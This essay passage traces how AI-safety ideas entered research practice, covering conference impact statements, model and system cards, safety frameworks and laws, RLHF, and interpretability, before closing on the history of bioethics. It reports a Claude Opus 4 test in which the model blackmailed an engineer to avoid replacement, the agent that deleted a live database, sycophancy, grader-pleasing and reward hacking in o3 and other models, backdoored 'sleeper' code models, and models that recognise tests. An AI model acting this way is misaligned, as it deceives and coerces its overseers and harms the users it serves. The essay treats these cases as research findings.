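NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after one year. The 2021 programme chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and two colleagues, explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (2021) that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how to write about it. The checklist asked, among other things, whether authors had described their work's limitations, shared their code and discussed possible negative effects on society. Authors had to fill it in, but the chairs said that answering "no" was sometimes fine and "not a grounds for rejection".

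The change made it easier to combine ethics with other good habits, but any discussion of social effects, including harm, now counted towards the page limit and took space from the rest of the paper. The chairs added a ninth page to make room, but authors could use it for another experiment instead.

NeurIPS (2026) still requires the checklist but tells authors that they need not include a section on broader impacts. ICML requires an impact statement from everyone, but its 2026 call for papers provides one that authors may copy word for word. In it, authors state that their work has many potential consequences for society, none of which they feel they must highlight. The organisers encourage authors to consider whether they have more to say, since an ethics reviewer may later read the statement.

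In *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, Jessica Hullman (2024) made fun of ICML's sentence and proposed that authors discuss harms in their review of related work, citing people who have studied them. Hullman, who had co-written the study with Nanayakkara, thought that machine-learning researchers were better at finding literature than at predicting social change. One reader replied that authors would copy the same few citations from each other. That seems likely if reviewers check only that a citation is present, and the existing statements have the same weakness.

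The exemption that matters most to the safety community is in ICML's *Research Ethics*. Authors must make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their work, but they need not fully address risks from "general-purpose methods being applied in unforeseeable or speculative ways". The exemption makes sense for a paper on faster matrix multiplication, because nobody can list everything that people might do with it. But it also excuses most authors from discussing the dangers that worry the safety community most, which concern general-purpose systems and have mostly not happened yet.

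The NLP conferences use a checklist of 23 questions and, from EMNLP 2025 on, publish the answers with each accepted paper (ACL Rolling Review, *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025). This allowed *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) to examine all 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers. Authors mostly answered "yes" to questions about citations, data and experiments, but much less often to those about ethics and risk.

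In 53% of the papers accepted to the main conference, the authors did not claim to have discussed any potential risks. Jinnath and Zhao call this dismissing the risks, which may be too harsh. They counted only 223 papers, about 12%, whose authors answered "no" to this question. Most of the other authors in the 53% therefore seem to have answered "not applicable", which may be accurate for some papers, such as one on the grammar of a dead language.

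Other answers are harder to excuse. The study's abstract puts the share of checklists that contradicted themselves at 6%, but its detailed results put it at 15.5% in the main conference (281 of 1,809) and 18.1% in the less selective companion track. Some authors said, for example, that they had not used or created any data, code or models, and then that they had documented them. When authors answered "no" and were supposed to explain, about 45% wrote nothing or no more than ten words, though a short explanation can be a good one.

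An earlier study of NLP checklists, which Jinnath and Zhao cite, found that papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates. Better papers may simply earn more "yes" answers, but an author who notices the pattern still has a reason to tick "yes", whatever the organisers say about honesty.

### What psychology changed

Psychologists faced a similar gap between what journals asked for and what they rewarded. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration published the results of repeating 100 psychology studies. Statistically significant effects were reported in 97% of the original studies but found in only 36% of the repetitions. Journals had preferred positive results for decades, so researchers left negative ones unpublished or tried different analyses until one gave a positive result.

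One remedy was preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypothesis and planned analysis before they collect data. A stronger remedy was the registered report, which the journal *Cortex* introduced in 2013. Researchers submit their plan before they have results. If reviewers approve the question and the method, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan.

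*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

A little arithmetic shows how odd the 96% is. Suppose that a share $t$ of tested hypotheses is true, that a study has a chance $w$ of detecting a true effect, and that 5% of false hypotheses pass by luck. The share of positive results is then

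$$wt + 0.05(1-t)$$

Even if every hypothesis were true, researchers would need a 96% chance of detecting each effect to get 96% positive results, and few psychology studies have samples large enough for that. If the registered reports had a 90% chance of detecting a true effect, their 44% rate of positive results implies that about 46% of their hypotheses were true. Ordinary studies of equally plausible hypotheses, with a 50% chance of detecting a true effect, should then produce only about 26% positive results.

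Scheel and colleagues did not run an experiment, so the gap may partly reflect researchers choosing registered reports for hypotheses they doubt. Of the 71 registered reports, 41 repeated earlier studies. But even among the 30 that tested something new, only 50% had positive results, so differences in subject matter would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

Preregistration alone seems to have much less effect. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker et al., 2024) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies typically had larger samples, but not a lower share of positive results. Preregistration added a document, but journals still saw the results before deciding which papers to publish.

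The NeurIPS statement was closer to preregistration than to registered reports. It added a paragraph to each paper but left the grounds for acceptance almost unchanged, whereas registered reports changed those grounds while researchers could still alter their plans. However, a psychologist who accepts early review gets a guarantee of publication in return, while a strict rule on social impact would mostly give authors another way to be rejected. Registered reports are also usually voluntary, and Scheel and colleagues found only 71 from a five-year period, while NeurIPS obtained 1,898 statements in one year.

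A programme at Stanford came closer to combining the two. From 2020, the university's AI institute withheld certain grants until a panel had discussed each project's risks to society with the researchers. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), who ran the programme, reported that 58% of the researchers they surveyed thought it had influenced the design of their project. Few researchers who wrote a 169-word statement could have said the same of that exercise. However, the survey was small, and respondents may have answered favourably because the panel could hold up their funding.

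Machine-learning conferences have mostly not followed psychology in accepting studies before their results are known. A 2020 NeurIPS workshop accepted proposals before the authors had run their experiments, but the main conference did not adopt the practice. In 2026 NeurIPS lets authors label a paper as a negative result and warns that the standard will be high. The label may help researchers publish a finding that a promising safety method does not work, although reviewers still see the results before deciding whether to accept the paper.

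### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

Reporting rules apply to research that people already plan to publish. Some people in the safety community also wanted researchers to be willing to withhold some of their work. OpenAI tried this in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible prose. It released a small version but withheld the training data and the full model, which was about twelve times as large. The company said it feared people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and abuse, and called the decision an experiment in responsible disclosure.

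Many machine-learning researchers responded with annoyance or jokes. Their field had a strong habit of sharing code and models, and they complained that nobody could check OpenAI's results. Some accused the company of frightening journalists to get attention. Hugh Zhang, in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019), argued that people would learn to distrust generated text as they had learned to distrust edited photographs.

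OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then the delay no longer achieved much, because two recent graduates of Brown University had published their own copy in August, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing, and Salesforce had released a slightly larger model in September.

GPT-2 turned out not to be very dangerous, so its staged release is poor evidence about whether staging would protect anyone from a dangerous model. It does show that holding a model back works only until somebody else is able and willing to train a similar one. Nine months was enough for a few outside groups to study how to detect generated text, but it would not have been enough to prepare society for a serious threat.

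The episode influenced later habits more than the jokes suggested. In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an online service, which let it charge for access and cut off people who misused the model. In 2023 it published almost nothing about how it had built GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Withholding work had looked like a sacrifice in 2019 but now suited the company's business, so such secrecy is weak evidence that a company is giving something up for safety.

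Mainstream conferences have also adopted the norm. Under the code of ethics in the NeurIPS handbook, authors should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as requiring users to agree to a code of conduct. NeurIPS can withdraw a paper that violates the code of ethics, but it has no power over companies that release a model without submitting a paper about it.

### From model cards to safety frameworks

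In 2019, at the conference that became FAccT, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues presented the model card, a short document describing what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. Like the NLP checklists, model cards spread widely without getting authors to write much about harm. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang and colleagues examined some 32,000 cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They found that authors filled in the section on training most often and were much less likely to complete those on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact.

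AI companies developed a longer version, the system card, which describes the tests they ran on a model before releasing it. System cards can contain embarrassing findings. In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed in its card for Claude Opus 4 that the model, when tested in a fictional scenario, often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. But companies could skip or postpone the cards when they were in a hurry. In spring 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available about three weeks before it published a card, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it was not a frontier model.

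In a safety framework, a company goes further and says in advance what it will do if a test goes badly. METR helped develop the idea, and Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. It set out levels of danger and the precautions each required, modeled on the safety levels for biological laboratories, which are closely related to the containment levels from Asilomar. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set.

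The frameworks have changed how companies behave to some extent. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make biological or chemical weapons, so it applied the stricter security and filters that its policy required. These measures cost money and sometimes blocked harmless questions. But companies can rewrite their own frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training unless it had adequate protections ready, arguing that stopping would not help if its competitors carried on.

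### The laws

Legislators in Europe and three American states have since turned parts of these frameworks into legal duties.

| Law | Main duties for developers of the most capable models | Start |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test models, assess and reduce the most serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect models against theft | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
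| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, and an independent audit every year | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

The laws apply to few companies. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. California's threshold is ten times higher, and only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that New York uses the same revenue limit and can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation. The laws will hardly affect university researchers, except that ICML now tells authors to comply with the EU's act where it applies to them.

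The three state laws mainly require companies to tell the public and the government what they are doing. SB 1047, the Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After the veto, the governor sought advice from a group of experts whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li of ImageNet, who had opposed the bill. The group recommended transparency, and SB 53 largely followed this advice. The EU goes further, since the European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

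A duty to publish a framework could produce the same empty compliance as a duty to write an impact statement, because companies choose most of their own limits. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so a cautious lawyer might advise promising less. Audits are the most promising remedy because an outsider checks the work itself. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, says in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that Illinois is the first state to require annual audits. How well audits work will depend largely on what auditors may see and who pays them.

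The safety community deserves more credit for these laws than for the NeurIPS statement. Its members developed the frameworks before any legislator asked for them, and its organisations campaigned for both Californian bills. As with recombinant DNA, a voluntary practice became compulsory within about three years, though this time through legislation.

### Review of what researchers may publish

While governments were requiring companies to disclose more, some companies became stricter about what their researchers could disclose. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had added a special review for papers on sensitive topics (*Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in AI research*). In at least three cases, managers had asked authors not to portray Google's technology negatively. That month Timnit Gebru left Google after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language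 models. She says Google fired her, while the company said she had resigned.

Safety researchers have met similar obstacles. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, left in October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he cited limits on what he could publish as one reason, although he thought some limits were reasonable for a company. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race*, that Google DeepMind held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. One employee told the newspaper that the company had blocked a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like an attack on a competitor. DeepMind said it continued to publish hundreds of papers a year.

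The safety community had itself argued for some of this secrecy. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its new research private by default because it feared that publishing would help people build dangerous systems sooner. A company can make the same argument in good faith about a method for training stronger models. The argument is much less convincing for a paper showing that a model is unsafe, but outsiders cannot tell which kind of paper a company has blocked, because they never see it.

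Selective publication also makes the papers that do appear less informative. Suppose a company's researchers finish ten reassuring safety studies and ten alarming ones, and managers approve all the reassuring ones but only two of the alarming ones. Readers will see 12 papers, 83% of them reassuring, even if every paper is accurate. Psychologists had the same problem when journals published mostly positive results. Registered reports would be a remedy here too, if a company committed to publishing a study before anyone knew its results. The whistleblower protections in California's law help only in extreme cases, because they cover employees who warn about catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, not those who want to publish an inconvenient paper.

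## Safety techniques that spread because they were useful

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the most widely used technique to have come out of the safety community. AI companies adopted it because it made their chatbots better, though no conference or legislature has ever required them to use it. Chemical companies also adopted the Ames test out of self-interest, before the law required it.

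A useful safety method can spread among people who aren't interested in the danger it was meant to address, so its inventors don't first have to win an argument about catastrophe. But they can't choose which of their methods spread, because customers and reviewers favor methods for their own reasons.

### Training a system on people's choices

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and learns to maximise a reward, a number that a formula calculates from what happened. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) started from the difficulty of writing that formula. Nobody knows how to define "scramble an egg well" using a robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula may reward something that nobody wants. The paper linked this difficulty to the worries of Bostrom, Russell and "Concrete Problems", which Christiano and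 his co-author Amodei had also helped write.

Other researchers had been training systems on human ratings for years, but in much simpler settings. Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought human judgement was too expensive for anything bigger. The method gets around this by training a second network to imitate the human judges:

1. The system acts in a simulated world, and software cuts its behaviour into clips of one or two seconds.
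2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one.
3. The second network, the reward model, learns to score clips so that its scores predict these choices.
4. The system trains by reinforcement learning to get high scores from the reward model, while people go on comparing new clips.

If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reward model's total scores for two clips, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

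$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. With scores of 2 and 1, the predicted chance that the person picks the first clip is 73%. If the person picks the second, training lowers $R_1$ and raises $R_2$, and once the scores are equal the prediction is 50%. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people click at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to 71% and limits the influence of any one careless click.

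A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed, and with human feedback the system never got past the first level of Q\*bert. But the method was cheap. Five hours of comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing cost about $25.

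The weaknesses were also visible from the start. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on indefinitely. OpenAI also described at the time a robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the people judging the clips.

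### From backflips to ChatGPT

GPT-3 learned to predict the next word of text from the internet. It might answer a question or follow it with five more, as a web page could. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI changed this with InstructGPT. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 on example answers written by contractors. It then had contractors compare the model's answers instead of clips, fitted a reward model to their choices, and trained the model to score well on it. Many of the prompts came from people who were already using OpenAI's models.

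The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the people using the model, some human feedback improved the answers more than a hundredfold increase in size did, a result few companies would ignore.

ChatGPT, released that November, used nearly the same method on conversations. By the end of 2023, Google, Meta and Anthropic had all released chatbots trained with RLHF. Academics took it up too, and a Stanford group found a way to train on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. Their paper was a runner-up for the main award at NeurIPS in 2023. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes RLHF as the precursor of the reinforcement learning on mathematics and code that now produces reasoning models.

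RLHF changed methods about as completely as any technique can, but its adoption is little evidence of whether companies will change their conduct, because they gave up nothing by using it.

### Did RLHF speed up AI?

Some people in the safety community think RLHF did more harm than good. They argue that it turned an awkward text predictor into a product, which attracted money that brought dangerous AI closer. Christiano answered them in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, soon after ChatGPT came out, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued with him in the comments.

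Christiano defends his work on RLHF partly by pointing to what researchers learned from it. He expects harder problems, such as models that mislead the people who grade them, and thinks researchers can't make much progress on these until somebody has built the simple version and watched it fail. Many of the more ambitious proposals also need parts that RLHF uses, above all a reward model that learns from judgements that are expensive to collect. He also argues that RLHF was coming anyway. Companies wanted chatbots that did as customers asked, and he thought that training on good example conversations would have worked nearly as well. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

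Habryka replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that it had led to about $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano called this unreasonable until he learned that Habryka was counting all investment in AI. Habryka put that total at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, which made $10 billion only 2% to 5% of it. Christiano then estimated that AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, because he expected the extra money to go more directly into building human-level AI. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

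These figures are guesses, but they show that the two men disagreed about weeks or months, not years. It is harder to say who else would have developed RLHF, and when. Its commercial value supports Christiano, because the more money a method makes, the sooner somebody will find it. Habryka said that the only other company with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI. DeepMind had described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, two months before ChatGPT, but Geoffrey Irving, who helped lead that work, had also come from OpenAI's safety team. So there is little evidence that anyone outside this small circle was close to developing RLHF in 2022, although a company that saw GPT-3's faults would have had good reason to try.

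A few months later Habryka thought he had a natural experiment. In February 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that threatened and insulted users. An outside observer had guessed that Microsoft trained it on example conversations without RLHF. If the guess was right, the nearest alternative to RLHF made a much worse product, and Christiano had underestimated RLHF's commercial importance. The argument depends heavily on that guess.

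### Learning to please the grader

The hand that hovered in front of the camera had learned to do what looked good to its judges, and chatbots can learn to flatter users in the same way. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o praise almost anything users wrote. The company said that one cause was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings.

Training can also strengthen a habit that it doesn't reward. Suppose half of a model's answers are good, and 60% of the good answers but 40% of the bad ones open with a compliment. Training that removes the bad answers raises the share with a compliment from 50% to 60%. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a small artificial system, where a trait that had no effect on reward became more common if it occurred more often in good answers, and rarer if it occurred more often in bad ones.

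A more worrying habit is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and does it even when its developers want something else. It's hard to detect because graders usually reward what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used invented documents to set the two against each other. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. They trained the other on documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leaders prefer finishing the task. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing a piece of code.

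The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. The early version's rates were 40% and 24%. The training in between had made the model far more sensitive to what the grader appeared to reward. The strength of this trend varied between tests, and neither version had yet gone through safety training.

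In that training, a computer program rather than a group of people graded the model, and the aim was to improve the model's abilities. The finding is therefore about a method closely related to RLHF, not RLHF itself. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes an Anthropic experiment in which learning to cheat on coding tasks made a model behave badly much more widely. Varied safety training with RLHF was one of three measures that countered this, so RLHF may even be part of the remedy. Both results slightly support Christiano's side of the argument, since researchers are now studying in real systems the failures he expected.

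### Constitutional training and red-teaming

RLHF requires people to read thousands of answers, some of them disgusting. In December 2022 Anthropic published a method that gives much of this work to the model. The company writes a list of principles, called a constitution. The model drafts an answer, criticises it against one of the principles and rewrites it, then trains on the rewritten answers. Next, a model picks the better of two answers according to the principles, and its choices replace many of the human ones used to train the reward model. Google researchers reported in 2023 that AI feedback worked about as well as human feedback for summarising text. It is also much cheaper, so companies have a reason to use it even if they have no interest in the philosophy of constitutions. A later OpenAI paper with a similar aim, *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial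 models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), reports that training on realistic scenarios that call for good behaviour improved results on dozens of tests, including in areas outside the training.

Red-teaming means attacking your own system to find its faults before somebody else does. The military and computer-security experts did it long before the safety community existed. In 2022 DeepMind used one language model to write questions that drew offensive answers from another, and Anthropic released nearly 39,000 attacks that people had written by hand. OpenAI hired more than 50 outside experts to attack GPT-4 before its release, and at a hackers' conference in Las Vegas in August 2023 more than 2,000 people attacked models from eight companies. Companies pay for this because a chatbot that explains how to make a bomb would cause a scandal. So their red teams look hardest for faults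 that a journalist or casual user would find in the first week, and a model that behaves well until it has access to something important could easily pass their tests.

### Interpretability without customers

Interpretability also spread widely, although few companies have found a way to make money from it. The 2023 critique *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* reports that its author had never seen anyone in industry use a well-known tool that highlights the parts of a picture a model relied on.

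Interpretability research appeals to researchers partly because a student can examine the inner workings of a small public model on one graphics chip, without a company's permission. The results can also be striking. One early discovery was the induction head, a component that helps a model continue a pattern. When the text so far is "ABABA", the induction head finds an earlier A that was followed by B and raises the chance that the model will produce another B. In 2024 Anthropic found a pattern of activity in one of its models that represented the Golden Gate Bridge. When the company strengthened the pattern, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every reply.

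AI companies also paid for interpretability teams. In an April 2025 essay, Amodei argued for more of this work and hoped it would lead to a kind of MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. He named commercial and scientific uses, such as explaining decisions where the law requires it and interpreting models that predict protein structure. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) set out a research agenda with co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard, MIT and several safety non-profits, a mixture that hardly any other safety topic has brought together.

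Part of this growth was existing work under a new name. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, recall that language-processing researchers were already studying the insides of neural networks in 2016. They had a popular workshop by 2018 and a place in ACL's main programme by 2020. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" that year to distinguish his work on image models from methods that highlight pixels. When he and others moved on to language models in 2021, researchers in that field were already using similar methods. Many of the newcomers published only on forums and blogs until mid-2023, so the older group often didn't know the newcomers existed.

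When the two groups met, the older one was irritated. Jacob Andreas of MIT joked in 2023 that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Probing means training a simple program to read some piece of information, such as a word's grammatical role, out of a model's internal activity. The older group objected to the newcomers' manners and the lack of credit, and also to their repeating mistakes it had already made and corrected. Not reading an established field's papers saves a minority time, but makes it harder to win allies in that field.

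Dan Hendrycks objects to mechanistic interpretability itself. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), he and Laura Hiscott argue that no short explanation can capture a model that takes up terabytes, and that any summary has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They list techniques that caused excitement and then disappointed. For example, some methods for highlighting pixels gave nearly the same picture after researchers replaced parts of the model with random numbers. They prefer to study broad patterns across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather without tracing every molecule. Hendrycks helped develop that alternative, so he isn't a neutral judge. Yonatan Belinkov, a leading language-processing researcher, criticised Hendrycks's paper on it for ignoring about five years of earlier work.

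Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which try to represent a model's internal activity as a short list of recognisable concepts. The team measured how accurately the list reproduced the original activity, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* acknowledges that nobody knew how useful a given level of accuracy was. When the team tried the lists on practical tasks, such as spotting harmful requests, simpler methods often did better. The team cut back this research in March 2025, and late that year it gave up fully reverse-engineering models as its main goal.

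The team now starts with a safety problem and a task that shows whether a method helps. Its favourite example is Anthropic's attempt to stop a model from recognising tests. Suppressing the internal pattern linked to being tested raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour on some tests from 0% to about 8%. Anthropic's researchers found that pattern by comparing the model's activity on just two prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Nanda (2025) used the same case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to urge other researchers to adopt the team's approach.

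A commenter on the team's post objected that nobody can predict how the most important discoveries will be useful, and that Newton could hardly have done so for mechanics. This is true of some discoveries, but the same argument could be used to excuse almost any research. The team thinks too many people were doing ambitious work with too few ways to notice if it was failing, but it does not want such work to stop.

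### What nobody will buy

"Concrete Problems" allows a fair comparison of useful and less useful safety work, because the same people described all the research problems in one paper. RLHF addressed two of them, objectives that are hard to write down and judgements that are expensive to collect, and within seven years nearly every chatbot used it. But the proposed penalty for side effects was still used mostly in small simulated worlds. A chatbot that only produces text cannot physically disturb its surroundings, so its users had little reason to miss the penalty.

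Interest in side effects grew once AI systems began to act on people's computers. In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database, and the company quickly separated test databases from live ones. The fix was ordinary engineering and did not use the penalties for side effects that safety researchers had worked on.

Other safety problems may not become embarrassing until it is too late. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) says that developers have reason to make systems fairly reliable but not to prepare them for extremely rare events. A company that tests a model in a million conversations will see a fault that occurs once in a thousand conversations about 1,000 times. It has only a 0.1% chance of seeing a catastrophic fault that occurs once in a billion.

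A remedy for a hidden fault can be even harder to sell, because the product may seem perfect. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which built cars that recognised emissions tests and polluted less during them. In January 2024 Anthropic published a similar experiment. It trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes if it gave 2024. A customer who tried such a model in 2023 would not have noticed the fault. Ordinary safety training, including reinforcement learning, did not reliably remove it.

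Researchers study rare and hidden faults, and good conferences accept their papers, so the gap is smaller for topics than for methods. But a company that adopts RLHF gets a better product within weeks. A thorough search for hidden faults takes months of work, and the best outcome is finding none.

### The rule against advancing capabilities

Since RLHF made models so much more useful, some safety researchers have proposed a rule that safety work should avoid improving capabilities. *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts that Hendrycks co-wrote in 2022, makes this one of its three principles. The reason is that a few dozen researchers who slightly improve AI as a side effect make no difference to a field of many thousands, but if the safety community recruits a large part of that field, "safety" could become another name for ordinary progress. The safetywashing study later found that this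 had happened on some benchmarks.

The rule is hard to apply in advance. Research on induction heads seemed only to help explain how models work, but in 2022 a Stanford group designing an alternative to the transformer used induction heads to test whether its design could handle language. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, some members of the safety community opposed publishing any interpretability research because they feared it would help others build better models. Withholding the research would also have kept it from the academics the community wanted to persuade. Almost any work that makes a model more reliable also makes more people willing to pay for it. Christiano compares avoiding such work to lobbying against a better tax code so that people will hate taxes more.

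A looser version of the rule is to judge research by whether it helps safety more than it helps capabilities, compared with what the field would have done anyway. This is more sensible, but it settles little, as the argument between Christiano and Habryka shows. They were looking back at one famous method and had the same facts, yet their estimates of the harm it had done differed severalfold.

RLHF spread because it was useful, and the rule also works against that. The less a technique improves a product, the better it satisfies the rule, but the less reason a company has to adopt it. Such techniques need another source of pressure, such as the Anthropic safety framework that required filters for Claude Opus 4. An early version of the filters, which the company described in 2025, cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%, but it needed about 24% more computing and didn't help customers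 with ordinary tasks.

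## Relations with the established field: bioethics, nanotechnology and cryonics

Researchers are more likely to adopt a technique that no customer wants if they respect the people who recommend it. A minority therefore has to decide whether to work inside the established field, ignore it, or tell everyone in it that they are wrong.

Luke Muehlhauser, who had moved from MIRI to Open Philanthropy, studied how other young fields had grown because his new employer wanted to build up research on AI risk. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), he concludes that founders mostly try the same obvious things, such as conferences, fellowships, professorships and research centres, and that these often work. These methods worked extremely well for bioethics but did little for molecular nanotechnology and cryonics. He read many of the histories quickly and warns that his impressions may be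 wrong, so it helps to check each case against other accounts.

### Bioethics fills a gap

American doctors had long settled ethical questions in medicine among themselves, but in the 1960s this became harder. A Seattle hospital with too few kidney dialysis machines asked a committee of mostly laypeople to choose which patients would get treatment and live. In 1972 the press revealed that the US Public Health Service had left about 400 Black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis, long after penicillin could have cured them. Most doctors did not want to spend their careers on such problems, but theologians, philosophers and lawyers did, and they began to call themselves bioethicists.

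Foundations gave early bioethicists somewhere to work. The Rockefeller Foundation helped start the Hastings Center in 1969, and the Kennedy Foundation paid for an institute at Georgetown University in 1971. Within three years, the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Muehlhauser estimates that early funders spent $10 million to $20 million on bioethics by the end of the 1970s. Even allowing for inflation, that is probably less than Coefficient Giving has spent on advanced AI since January 2024.

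Bioethicists had advice ready when officials and judges needed it. After the syphilis scandal, Congress set up a commission on research with human subjects, and Tom Beauchamp of the Georgetown institute drafted its best-known report. In 1976 New Jersey's highest court ruled that the father of Karen Quinlan, a young woman in a coma, could have her respirator switched off. The court also suggested that hospitals consult ethics committees in such cases, and a later presidential commission published a model law for setting up these committees.

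The results were unusually easy to measure. Of the 102 American medical schools surveyed in 1972, 94 replied. None of those required a course in medical ethics, and 15 taught no ethics at all. By 1984, 84% of schools required a course. A survey published in 1983 found ethics committees in 4.3% of hospitals with more than 200 beds, and another found them in 60% of hospitals in 1985. The two surveys may not have covered the same kinds of hospital, so the true rise could have been less abrupt. The body that accredits American hospitals then required them to have such a committee or an equivalent.

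A textbook helped settle what the new courses taught. Publishers had no reason to produce books on the subject while no school required it. When schools suddenly needed one, they found *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), which Beauchamp had written with James Childress. Its four principles were much less vague than the doctors' own code had been, and generations of medical students learned them: autonomy, justice, doing good and avoiding harm.

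Historians disagree about why the doctors lost control of medical ethics. David Rothman's *Strangers at the Bedside* (1991) stresses new technology and research scandals. Robert Baker's *Before Bioethics* (2013), which Muehlhauser quotes at length, objects that Europe had the same machines but did not hand medical ethics to outsiders. Baker blames the American Medical Association, which from 1903 to the 1970s left each doctor to interpret its ethical principles alone, and so had no authoritative position to bring to a negotiation with the government. The Dutch medical association did have one, and it worked out rules on euthanasia with the legal authorities without giving bioethicists a major role. In Britain, the National Health Service quietly reserved dialysis for younger patients.

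The contrast with Europe is less sharp than Baker suggests. In 1982 the British government chose the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead its inquiry into embryo research, and the resulting law adopted her committee's 14-day limit on experiments. Duncan Wilson's *The Making of British Bioethics* (2014) links the rise of such outsiders to politicians who wanted more external oversight of the professions. So outsiders took over in Britain too, though later and less completely. In both countries this happened when a government wanted answers that the profession was not providing, or that the public no longer trusted it to provide.

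### Drexler and the chemists

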